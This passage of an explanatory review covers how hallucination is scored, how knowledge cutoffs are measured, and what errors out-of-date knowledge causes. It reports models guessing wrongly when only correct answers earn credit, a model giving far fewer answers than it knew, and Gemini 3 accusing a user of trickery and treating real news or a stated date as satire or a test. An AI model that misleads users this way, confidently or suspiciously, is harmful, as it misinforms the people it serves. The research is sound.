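Their remedy is an "open rubric", which means that the question itself states how the evaluator will score errors and abstentions. Penalizing errors is an old idea, and Wei and colleagues described a penalty for SimpleQA, but telling the model about the penalty is new. Students guess more freely on an exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, and a model can adjust its guessing in the same way only if the prompt includes the scoring rules.

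If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the threshold for answering is the same as with the SimpleQA penalty:

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative points by giving 1 for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty version's scores of 1, 0 and −*L*. For example, a penalty of 3 corresponds to a reward of 0.75 for abstaining. A model that is 80% sure of its answer should then answer under either version. Under the penalty, answering earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Under the reward, answering earns 0.8 points on average, and abstaining earns 0.75. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version because they consider it easier to understand.

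To test the idea, they gave the SimpleQA questions to four models in February 2026, with and without a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the average score without this check, then with it:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
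|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no stated rule, the check lowers every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro loses 10 correct answers per 100 questions, but its wrong answers fall from about 28 to about 9, which an accuracy score doesn't show. With a stated rule, the check raises every score, including with penalties of 3 and 9.

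When the stated rule gives no reason to abstain, a model whose two answers conflict picks the better one instead of abstaining. The gains in the middle column, such as the rise from 0.71 to 0.73, therefore come from a second attempt at the question, not from abstaining, which lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 10 points in the first column.

A hidden penalty would also have removed most of the problem. When Kalai and colleagues scored the answers from the first column with a hidden penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and helped the other three models too. The main score on AA-Omniscience uses the same penalty. The case for stating the rule therefore depends on whether models change their behavior when they know it.

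The scoring rule stated in a prompt can change how often a model answers wrongly. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini answered 16% of the questions correctly and 21% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63%. When the prompt included a rule that only correct answers would earn credit and an instruction to make its best guess, the model answered 22% of the same questions correctly and 77% wrongly. This change also put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini, which guesses nearly all the time anyway, on accuracy. O4-mini had led 21% to 16% with no rule stated, but trailed 20% to 22% under the new prompt.

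All four models in the main experiment abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, they all had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The experiment shows which option a developer would choose based on accuracy alone, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from such choices. Live in the Future calls GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate the clearest confirmation of the theory so far, but one model's high rate could also come from other aspects of its training.

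Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 2011." They also acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Someone asking about the safe dose of a medicine doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. The model has to infer from the question how serious a mistake would be, and a test with a stated penalty can't measure whether it does.

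## What is a knowledge cutoff, and can it be located?

A model's declared cutoff is the date its developer publishes as its knowledge cutoff. Its effective cutoff is the date at which tests show its knowledge falling off, and its self-reported cutoff is the date it outputs when asked. These dates can be years apart. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, has a declared cutoff in mid-2024, an effective cutoff of September 2023 according to a test with news questions, and a self-reported cutoff of September 2021.

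Even declared cutoffs don't all mean the same thing. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the dates developers publish. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. OpenAI declares April 30, 2026, for GPT-6 Astra but discloses that some training data may date from as late as August 6.

### Old pages in new training data

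Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff. They define it for one resource at a time, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. To find that version they use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, and better predictions bring the number down.

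Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of results for each month, and averaged the rest. They defined a model's effective cutoff as the month with the lowest average.

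The method gave the expected answer for models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text with a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia pages from that month. But RedPajama, an open model whose training data includes a 2023 snapshot, had its lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues examined its public training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia pages were versions from before 2023, most of them from Common Crawl. A crawl from 2023 also picks up pages that other websites copied from Wikipedia years earlier.

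Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss many, including some pairs that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Falcon-RW's developers left out every page from Wikipedia's own site, but this open model still matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020 because its training data included copies from other sites. Removing duplicates can also make the problem worse. The Pile deliberately includes its Wikipedia snapshot three times. When the Pythia developers trained a second set of models without the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier because old copies from the web made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

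A model's training data can extend past its effective cutoff in this sense. For example, a model can match the Wikipedia of 2019 most closely and still have learned who won an election in 2022. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared the perplexity method's dates with the actual end of the training data for 13 models that had only gone through pretraining, and found an average gap of 2.7 years. They got closer with a method based on verb tense. After "In 1960 there," a model gives most of the probability to past-tense verbs such as "was," but when the year in the prompt is late enough, it favors "is" or "will." The year of that switch was off by 0.85 years on average.

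Old copies are one reason for a gap. Another is that people go on writing about an event for years, so the most recent events are always underrepresented. Training data that ends in June 2026 contains 15 years of pages that name Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive, but only about two months of pages about the announcement of his successor. Since models learn rarely mentioned facts poorly, their knowledge should become sparser before the cutoff even if the data is complete up to that date.

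Later training can instead move the cutoff forward by adding newer text. OLMo 2, an open model, is pretrained in two stages, first on a large collection of web pages and then on a smaller, selected set. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year of the grammatical switch rose between the stages from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version of the model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one.

### Finding the drop with news questions

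Calculating perplexity requires a model's output probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for closed models. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) use only the model's answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, then checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known before the event. For example, a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024, qualifies, but one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 does not.

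Each model answers all the questions, about seven for every week of news, and is instructed to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. DeepSeek-V3 grades each reply against the stored answer, giving 2 points for a full match, 1 for a partial match and 0 for none. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (kappas of 0.81 and 0.83).

An algorithm called PELT then puts the scores in order of date and looks for changepoints, the dates at which the average shifts. In its usual form for this task, it divides the series into segments so as to minimize

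Σ (score − average of its segment)² + *β* × (number of changepoints).

Without the penalty *β*, the algorithm could fit the scores perfectly by giving each its own segment. With it, a changepoint survives only if it reduces the squared error by more than *β*. Pęzik and colleagues treat the drops it finds as possible boundaries of the training data. These are three of their results:

| | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
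|---|---|---|---|
| Declared cutoff | November 2024 | January 2025 | Mid-2024 |
| Self-reported cutoff | Late 2023 | April 2024 | September 2021 |
| Detected drops | November 2024, January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | September 2023 |
| Average score before the first drop | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| Abstentions before the first drop | 6.5% | 29% | 6% |
| Abstentions after the last drop | 77% | 95% | 32% |

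Grok 4 comes close to the simple picture of a cutoff. It does well on questions about the period up to late 2024 and abstains on most later ones, and this drop in performance matches its declared cutoff date. GPT-OSS-120B still attempts most questions after its drop, with an average score of only 0.19.

The model's drop also looks less sharp in the monthly scores, which Pęzik and colleagues publish on the benchmark's online leaderboard. It averaged 0.79 for events in 2022, 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. This decline is fairly gradual, but PELT can only represent it as one or more steps. The model averaged about 0.27 for the first half of 2024 and about 0.14 after that, so it may well have trained on some text from 2024, as OpenAI's date implies, without learning much from it.

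The leaderboard also covers newer models, up to the end of 2025. For Gemini 3 Pro, the detected drop is in December 2024, one month before the declared cutoff. GPT-5 has drops in June and October 2024, on either side of its declared cutoff of September 30. Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret. Its drops are in August 2022 and January 2025, but its listed cutoff is August 2025, which may be when its training data ends, not its reliable knowledge. The 2022 drop is small, and it would be very misleading to treat it as the cutoff, because the model averaged 1.57 for events in 2021 and still averaged 1.40 for events in 2024.

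### Does an early drop reveal a training stage?

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's two drops may correspond to two phases of training, the first on data up to early 2023 and the second on a limited amount of newer text. If so, they argue, the declared cutoff of January 2025 may hide a loss of knowledge that began almost two years earlier.

The paper's own results give reason to doubt that each drop marks the end of a training stage. Of the 35 models tested, 13 models from nine developers have a drop between February 12 and 26, 2023. The nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same two weeks. A shared cause is more likely, such as a change in the public web data that they all use or in the questions. The March 2023 questions do seem harder than those from the surrounding months. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 1.71 in February to 1.11 in March,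 then recovered to 1.43 in April, and Gemini 2.0 Flash shows the same dip, though both models have much later cutoffs. PELT compares each model only with itself, so it can't distinguish harder questions from weaker knowledge.

Abstention also accounts for much of the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, while its abstention rate rose from 28.7% to 46.8%. If abstentions scored zero, as the grading scale implies, its average on the questions it attempted was 1.75 both before the drop (1.25/0.713) and after it (0.93/0.532), so it answered fewer questions, but equally well on average. The model may have abstained more because its training data covered these events less, or because training made it cautious about recent dates.

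There is better evidence for a separate stage in 2024. Thinner coverage would make scores keep falling as the cutoff approaches, but Claude Sonnet 4's average rose from about 0.65 for events from March to June 2024 to 1.10 for events from August to November. The later questions were probably no easier, since Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower on them. Each period had roughly 120 questions, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic may have added recent text late in training, or given it more weight. PELT did not detect the rise and treated everything from February 2023 to December 2024 as a single segment.

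### Knowledge that abstention hides

Li and colleagues measured how much information a model can contain without giving it in its answers. Their benchmark has 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, such as US inflation in a given month or the day a stock index reached its low. There are 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, each with four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. They gave several models the questions for January to September 2026 twice, once with a forced choice and once with "I don't know" as an extra option.

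When it had to choose, GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% right. With the extra option, it abstained on 96.4% of questions and got only 3.5% of the total right. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, the forced-choice result means that it knew a share *k* of the answers such that

*k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*) = 0.538,

which gives *k* ≈ 0.38. On this rough estimate, it knew ten times as many answers as it was willing to give. (It may also have ruled out some options with partial knowledge, in which case *k* is too high.) The few answers it did volunteer were 98.4% correct. A test like LLMLagBench, which tells models not to speculate, could easily place the cutoff of such a model too early.

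Forced choice has its own weakness, because a person who asks a chatbot a question doesn't supply four options. The earlier date may be more useful to someone who wants to know what the model will answer. A researcher testing whether a model can predict share prices needs the later date, since a model may appear to predict a price that it memorized.

### Asking the model

Asking a model for its cutoff is the simplest way to locate it, but the answers are inaccurate. Grok 4 was off by about a year and GPT-OSS-120B by more than two years. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which was the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. It may have learned that date from text about ChatGPT or text generated by it.

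Van Adrichem and colleagues also tracked what models state as the current year. During pretraining, OLMo 2's average answer ranged from 2011 to 2016, depending on the wording of the prompt. After training on examples of good replies, both versions always gave 2023, the most common year in those examples. An instruction at the start of a conversation changed the stated year 94.6% of the time, but changed the year of the grammatical switch only 1.7% of the time. The year a model states is therefore weak evidence of what its pretraining data contained.

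Models are also poor at reporting which facts they know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with dated US facts about the economy, share prices and interest rates, leaving out cases where repeating the previous month's value would have given the right answer. GPT-5 chose the correct value for 76% of the remaining facts, but when a separate question asked it to give the value and say whether it knew it, it claimed to know only 38%. Within the period its knowledge covers, it was right on 75% of the facts it said it did not know. After that period, it was right on 33%, not far above the 27% expected from guessing.

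Errors in the other direction are worse for a user. On these facts, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, but its responses still claimed knowledge for dates up to early 2023. Its declared cutoff is December 2023, and its scores on LLMLagBench's news questions drop in February and September 2023. All of these dates may be correct, because a single month's exchange rate or share price gets much less coverage than a major news story, so a model's knowledge of such figures can run out years earlier.

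### Models released in 2026

LLMLagBench's published questions stop in October 2025, too early to test a model whose data runs into 2026. Li and colleagues' financial questions reach September 2026. They fit each model's monthly accuracy with a high level, a straight decline and a low level, and take the first month at the low level as the boundary of its knowledge. To see how much the date depends on the choice of questions, they repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples. The last column gives the middle 90% of the results:

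| Model | Released | Declared cutoff | Measured boundary | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 |

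Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were harder, which Pęzik and colleagues did not do. They gave the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models, which could not have known any of the answers. From the first four months of each test period to the last four, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points and the older models' by 4. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the declines were 10 and 4 points. Gemini's estimated boundary matches Google's stated cutoff exactly, but the estimate rests on a small decline, and Google warns that in some domains the model's knowledge stops in January 2025.

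A single date also hides differences between topics. Claude Haiku 5.5's boundary is March 2026 for overall market movements, June for industry news, and August for economic policy. For individual asset prices, Li and colleagues found no significant decline.

They conclude that OpenAI's declared dates are conservative, since the measured boundaries are two and four months later. But the boundary is the month when accuracy reaches its lowest level, so most of the loss has already happened by then. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy falls from November 2025 to June 2026, and OpenAI's declared date of February is near the middle of that decline. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy on these questions starts falling in October 2025 and reaches its low level in June 2026, the month Anthropic gives as the end of the model's reliable knowledge.

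## What errors does out-of-date knowledge cause?

When the world changes after a model's knowledge cutoff, the model may repeat the old answer, make up a new one, or treat a true report of the change as fiction. Repeating the old answer is the most familiar of these errors, and researchers disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

### Is a stale answer a hallucination?

Suppose a model without search states in October 2026 that Tim Cook is Apple's chief executive. Anyone who checks answers against the real world will call this a hallucination, because it is false and carries no warning. The reader gets the wrong name whether the model learned it from an old web page or invented it.

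Bang and colleagues define hallucination by the training data, so they would not count an out-of-date answer as a hallucination if the model accurately reproduced what it learned. The remedy for such an answer is newer information. Some journalists and fact-checkers also separate the two errors. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, lists the ways chatbots get news wrong. It has one entry for fabricated facts, "including 'hallucinations'," and another for out-of-date information, both under accuracy. Full Fact goes further and scores them under separate criteria, factuality and timeliness.

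One weakness in the case for excusing stale answers is that a page from 2025 that calls Cook chief executive is evidence about 2025, while the model's reply is a claim about October 2026. On a strict reading, the training data supports only a dated statement, such as "Cook was chief executive as of January 2026." But this reading is too strict to be much use, because most facts last and a model has to answer as if they do. It would make even "Paris is the capital of France" unsupported.

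The other, more serious weak point is that a model asked who holds a job may name someone who left it years before the model's cutoff, even though its training data probably named the successor too. Such an answer is out of date, but it isn't faithful to the latest information the model had.

### Old names and invented names

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) sorted models' answers to show how often they were outdated. They used Wikidata, a public database, to get dated lists of everyone who had held a position. Their data covers 1,342 facts of four kinds: heads of government (including US governors), head coaches, chairs of organizations, and owners of companies. They turned these facts into 3,511 questions, each asking who held a position in a particular year between 2010 and 2026.

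They explain their five categories with a sports team. Coach A was in charge until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from 2023 on. Somebody asks two models who coaches the team in 2026:

| Answer | Model with a 2024 cutoff | Model with a 2022 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | Anachronism | Stale recall |
| B | Anachronism | Obsolete-current |
| C | Stable-correct | Outside the five categories |
| D, who is not on the list | Outside the five categories | Confabulation |

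The last change of coach came before the first model's cutoff, so its cutoff doesn't excuse naming A or B. The second model's training data ended while B was still coach, so B is the best answer it could have learned, but A was already wrong by then. "Confabulation" is the paper's term for a fabricated answer.

Elbadry and colleagues put the questions to six small open models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. Their counts for the six models add up to 2,753 wrong answers that named a former holder of the position. Of these, 396 (14%) named the person who held it at the model's cutoff. The rest named someone who had left before then, although a few may name someone who took over later, because some questions were about earlier years. The argument that a stale answer is faithful to the training data therefore clearly applies to only a small share of the old names these models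 gave.

One likely reason is that the web is full of old pages and copies of them, which Cheng and colleagues found to be a cause of early effective cutoffs. A coach who left in 2020 after ten years in the job may still appear on far more pages than their successor.

Fabrication was more common than staleness when the position had changed hands after the cutoff. Of the 2,989 wrong answers that Elbadry and colleagues sorted for such facts, 72% matched nobody on the list. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because Wikidata may be missing a real former coach, or the matching program may not have recognized a nickname. The share may also depend on model size. Two of the six models were from Google's Gemma 2 family, and the share was 73% for the one with 2 billion parameters but 52% for the one with 9 billion. The larger model has presumably learned more of the old names, so it invents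 names less often.

### A signal inside the model

The main purpose of the study was to find out whether anything inside a model indicates that a fact has changed since its cutoff. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, on the hidden state at the start of the model's answer. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state **h** by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

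score = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* to give high scores to facts that changed after the cutoff and low scores to facts that didn't. The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%.

The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Eleven methods that rely on the model's confidence, the consistency of its answers or internal signs of truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to guessing.

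Confidence does not reliably identify stale answers, because a model can assign high confidence to an old name. Among the stale-recall answers, 31% had higher confidence than the typical correct answer. A consistency check like the one Kalai and colleagues used detects many fabricated answers, since the model tends to produce a different one each time, but it can miss stale answers because they are often the same every time.

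A probe could also score well just by detecting the year in a question, because questions about recent years are more likely to involve a change. When Elbadry and colleagues tested only questions about years after the cutoff, the AUROC fell by 0.09 on average. The results above are from this harder test.

The probe might also have learned which positions change hands often. To check this, the researchers built a rival score that uses nothing but each position's history. If the position changed hands *ρ* times a year before the cutoff, and the question is about a date *t* years after it, the estimated chance of a change is

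1 − e^(−*ρt*).

For a team that replaces its coach every two years, *ρ* is 0.5 per year, so the chance of a change within two years is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. This formula had an AUROC of 0.71, better than every method based on confidence, although it uses no information from the model. The probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on the same questions. The formula can't rank positions whose holder had never changed before the cutoff, but the probe had an AUROC of 0.78 on those.

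In another test, two models with different cutoffs answered the same questions about positions whose holders changed between the two cutoffs. The probe for the older model gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time, which suggests that the signal depends on what each model learned. However, the largest comparison used 985 questions, more than a fifth of the data, so some of them may concern facts that the probes had trained on, which would weaken the result.

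A model can't have a record of an event that happened after its training, so any sign of the event inside it must be a kind of forecast. Elbadry and colleagues suggest that several candidate names compete while the model recalls an answer, and that a trace of this competition remains in the hidden state without affecting the reply. The probe worked better for people whose names often appear near dates in a large public collection of web text, with an AUROC of 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest.

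### Choosing which answers to check

A detector like this could help a system decide when to look something up. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that can check only 20% of its answers against Wikidata and has to rely on the model for the rest. The table shows how many of the stale facts each way of choosing would catch:

| How the system chooses what to check | Stale facts caught |
|---|---|
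| At random | 20% |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 24% |
| A probe trained to detect wrong answers | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the first token of the answer | 45% |
| How often the position changed hands in the past | 49% |
| The probe for changed facts | 63% |

The 45% for first-token uncertainty is surprisingly high for a signal that did little better than guessing in the earlier test, so the exact gap between the methods may not be reliable. A second experiment counted only wrong answers that named a real holder of the position. The probe caught 66% of these, and the best confidence-based method caught 34%.

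The effect on overall accuracy was modest. When 20% of answers were checked, accuracy was 76.5% if the probe selected them, 73.0% if they were selected by first-token uncertainty and 71.7% if they were chosen at random. The probe was designed to find stale answers, and many of the models' errors were of other kinds. The simulation assumed that every check returns the right answer, which a real search wouldn't always do.

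All six models are tiny by current standards, and the names of office-holders and owners are unusually clear-cut facts. The results held up fairly well when the researchers extended the data to 18 kinds of fact, including titles and sports clubs. A probe trained on 17 of them had an average AUROC of 0.82 on the one left out. But the questions cover only years in which one person held the position throughout, so "Who runs Apple in 2026?" wouldn't qualify, even though stale answers are most likely in the months around a handover. The method also requires access to a model's hidden states, which customers of closed models usually don't have.

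### Outdated medical advice

Changes in medical guidelines are less clear-cut than changes of coach, and an outdated answer about them can do more harm. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, for example, has revised its treatment advice several times since 2018 as new drugs became available. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of series of guidelines like this one, each from one organization on one topic, and looked for recommendations that had changed. From these they built TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions with five options each: the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible but wrong ones, and "I don't know."

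GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% of the time, and one of the other two wrong options 3% of the time. The remaining replies were abstentions or contained no valid choice. The outdated option accounted for 84% of GPT-5's wrong choices, compared with about a third if it had picked wrong answers at random. So when GPT-5 gets a guideline wrong, it usually gives advice that was once correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figure was 64%, which is further evidence that a larger share of small models' errors are fabricated.

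These errors are only partly due to the cutoff. The current guidelines in the benchmark date from 2008 to 2026, so the training data should have covered many of the changes. Accuracy also declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues think newer guidelines appear less often in the training data, as recent events do.

The models also did badly on questions about past guidelines, even though they tended to give old advice. When the year in each question was changed so that the old recommendation became the right answer, accuracy was between a quarter and about half of its level for the current guidelines. In one comparison, GPT-5 got 80% of the current recommendations right and 38% of the historical ones, and medical search tools helped only a little. Models seem to learn many of the recommendations without reliably learning which year each belongs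 to.

In another test, the model had to say, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether it agreed with the old recommendation and whether it agreed with the new one, given the latest guideline at the time. Ideally, its answers would switch once, in the year of the update. GPT-5's answers did so in fewer than 4% of cases and followed no clear pattern in 78%. The test is harsh because each case requires 54 answers. If one odd answer is enough to spoil the pattern, a model that answered correctly 98% of the time, with errors spread at random, would produce a clean pattern in only about a third of cases.

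The answer key may also be unreliable, because language models identified the changes between guidelines, checked them and wrote the questions. An outdated option might still be good advice according to a different medical society.

Knowledge can also be too new for a question. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that, when asked about Twitter as of May 2015, mentioned Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company. Telling models to use only information from before a certain date prevented more of these errors than telling them to pretend it was that date.

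### Right name, wrong date

A model can name the right officeholder but get the date they took office wrong. Most benchmarks miss this error because they check only the name. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second score, time accuracy, which measures whether the dates in a model's explanation are correct.

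One benchmark starts from a database in which each row records a fact with a start and end date, such as a president's term. A program writes a database query, a language model turns the query into an ordinary question, and the query returns the correct name and date. The tested model has to give the dates it relied on, and another language model checks them. In one example, a model correctly named the king of Sweden but gave the wrong start date for his reign.

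These are some of the results for questions about current facts from Wikipedia:

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and right date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6% | 56.7% |
| Average of all eight models | 56.9% | 35.2% |

Requiring the right date lowered the average score by 21.7 percentage points, so about 38% of the correct answers came with a wrong date. It also moved Llama 3.1 from third place to first. On a set of questions about same-sex marriage laws, the average fell by 43 points. All eight models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date, but the method would work just as well on newer models.

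Grading errors may account for some of the drop, since the grader was right about 91% of the time when the researchers checked it by hand. A model that gets the date wrong may still have known the name instead of guessing it, because people write "King Carl XVI Gustaf" far more often than they write the date he came to the throne.

The score is of limited use for catching stale answers. A model that said in October 2026 that Tim Cook had run Apple since August 2011 would be out of date but have the start date right, and that correct detail might make the answer more convincing. A reader would learn more from the date of the model's latest information about Apple.

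### Outdated answers from news assistants

Chatbots with search should have less trouble with recent changes, but they can still give stale answers. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), written with the BBC, reports that 45% had at least one significant problem and 20% had a significant accuracy problem.

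The 20% includes invented as well as outdated information, so it isn't a rate of stale answers. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that outdated information was one of the most common problems. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as Pope in at least one answer after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German broadcaster DW, reports that answers DW collected named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office.

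These errors can come from at least two places, the model's stored knowledge and outdated sources. When ChatGPT named Francis, the page it cited had the correct information, so the model probably relied on its stored knowledge instead. Copilot, however, accurately cited a 2023 article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC when it said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. Copilot's answer was faithful to its source, and a later knowledge cutoff might not have prevented the error. The assistant needed to take the article's date into account. Gizmodo's *AI Assistants Get News Wrong 45% of the Time, Study Finds* describes a case with an even older source, in which Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

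Sometimes an assistant has the right date but doesn't compare it with today's. In June 2025, Copilot wrote that two NASA astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February," although they had already returned.

The assistants had the most trouble with stories that changed quickly. Not counting problems with sources, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Of 3,113 questions, including some that individual broadcasters added, the assistants refused to answer only 17.

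In the study, researchers asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible, which narrowed the choice of pages and may have made old articles more likely to turn up. The models tested are now well out of date, and they were already improving at the time. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Full Fact's 2026 benchmark suggests that the problem persists, and the charity points out that outdated answers matter most when the facts affect people's rights or the benefits they can claim.

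### Rejecting real news

The opposite error is to treat a true report as false because it is newer than the model's knowledge. In a well-known case, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release in November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the model repeatedly gave the year as 2024, the last year its pretraining data covered. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet access at first and that its replies included accusations of trickery against Karpathy. Once it could look up current information, its replies gave the correct date and included an apology.

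Search doesn't always clear up the confusion. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from early 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before its answers. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it described the 2026 news reports it had found, which mentioned a second Trump term, as a sign of "alternate reality or satire." In reply to another question, it treated real AI models such as GPT-5.2 as speculation about the future. The post's author found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so a test that scores only final answers would mostly miss this problem.

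Out-of-date knowledge does more damage when a model's verdict decides what a person sees. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a small company that uses AI models to filter the morning's news. In August 2026, one model picked out an announcement from Anthropic about a standard for connecting AI agents to laboratory equipment. A second model dismissed it as probably invented, partly because a detail about lasers in a quantum computer sounded made up. The announcement was real, and opening Anthropic's web page was enough to confirm it.

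These individual cases don't show how often the error happens. It happens because a model has no record of either real events after its cutoff or invented ones. It has to go by how plausible a report sounds, and real news often sounds implausible. Some caution is useful, because a model that accepted every report would accept more fakes, like the aircraft window in Full Fact's earlier trial.

A model that treats the last month of its training data as the present will almost always get today's date wrong, because models are released some time after their cutoff. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has a declared cutoff of January 2025 and was ten months out of date when it was released.

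Putting the current date in the model's instructions sometimes fixes the problem. Churchill reports that it worked for a panel of AI judges at the same company, which had unanimously rejected a real research finding because its dates looked like science fiction. But in one example in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the prompt gave the date as February 12, 2026, and Gemini treated this as further evidence that somebody was testing it.

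## What if the answer key is older than the model?

Answer keys go out of date just as models do, and a model can then lose points for giving an up-to-date answer. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, includes the question "What is the most populated country in the world?" Its key lists China, which India has since overtaken, so the grader marks "India" wrong.

An outdated answer key was correct when it was written, so checking it then would not have caught the problem. Some answers may also be older than the benchmark. SelfAware, for example, took questions from datasets that were already several years old.

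### How many answers have expired?

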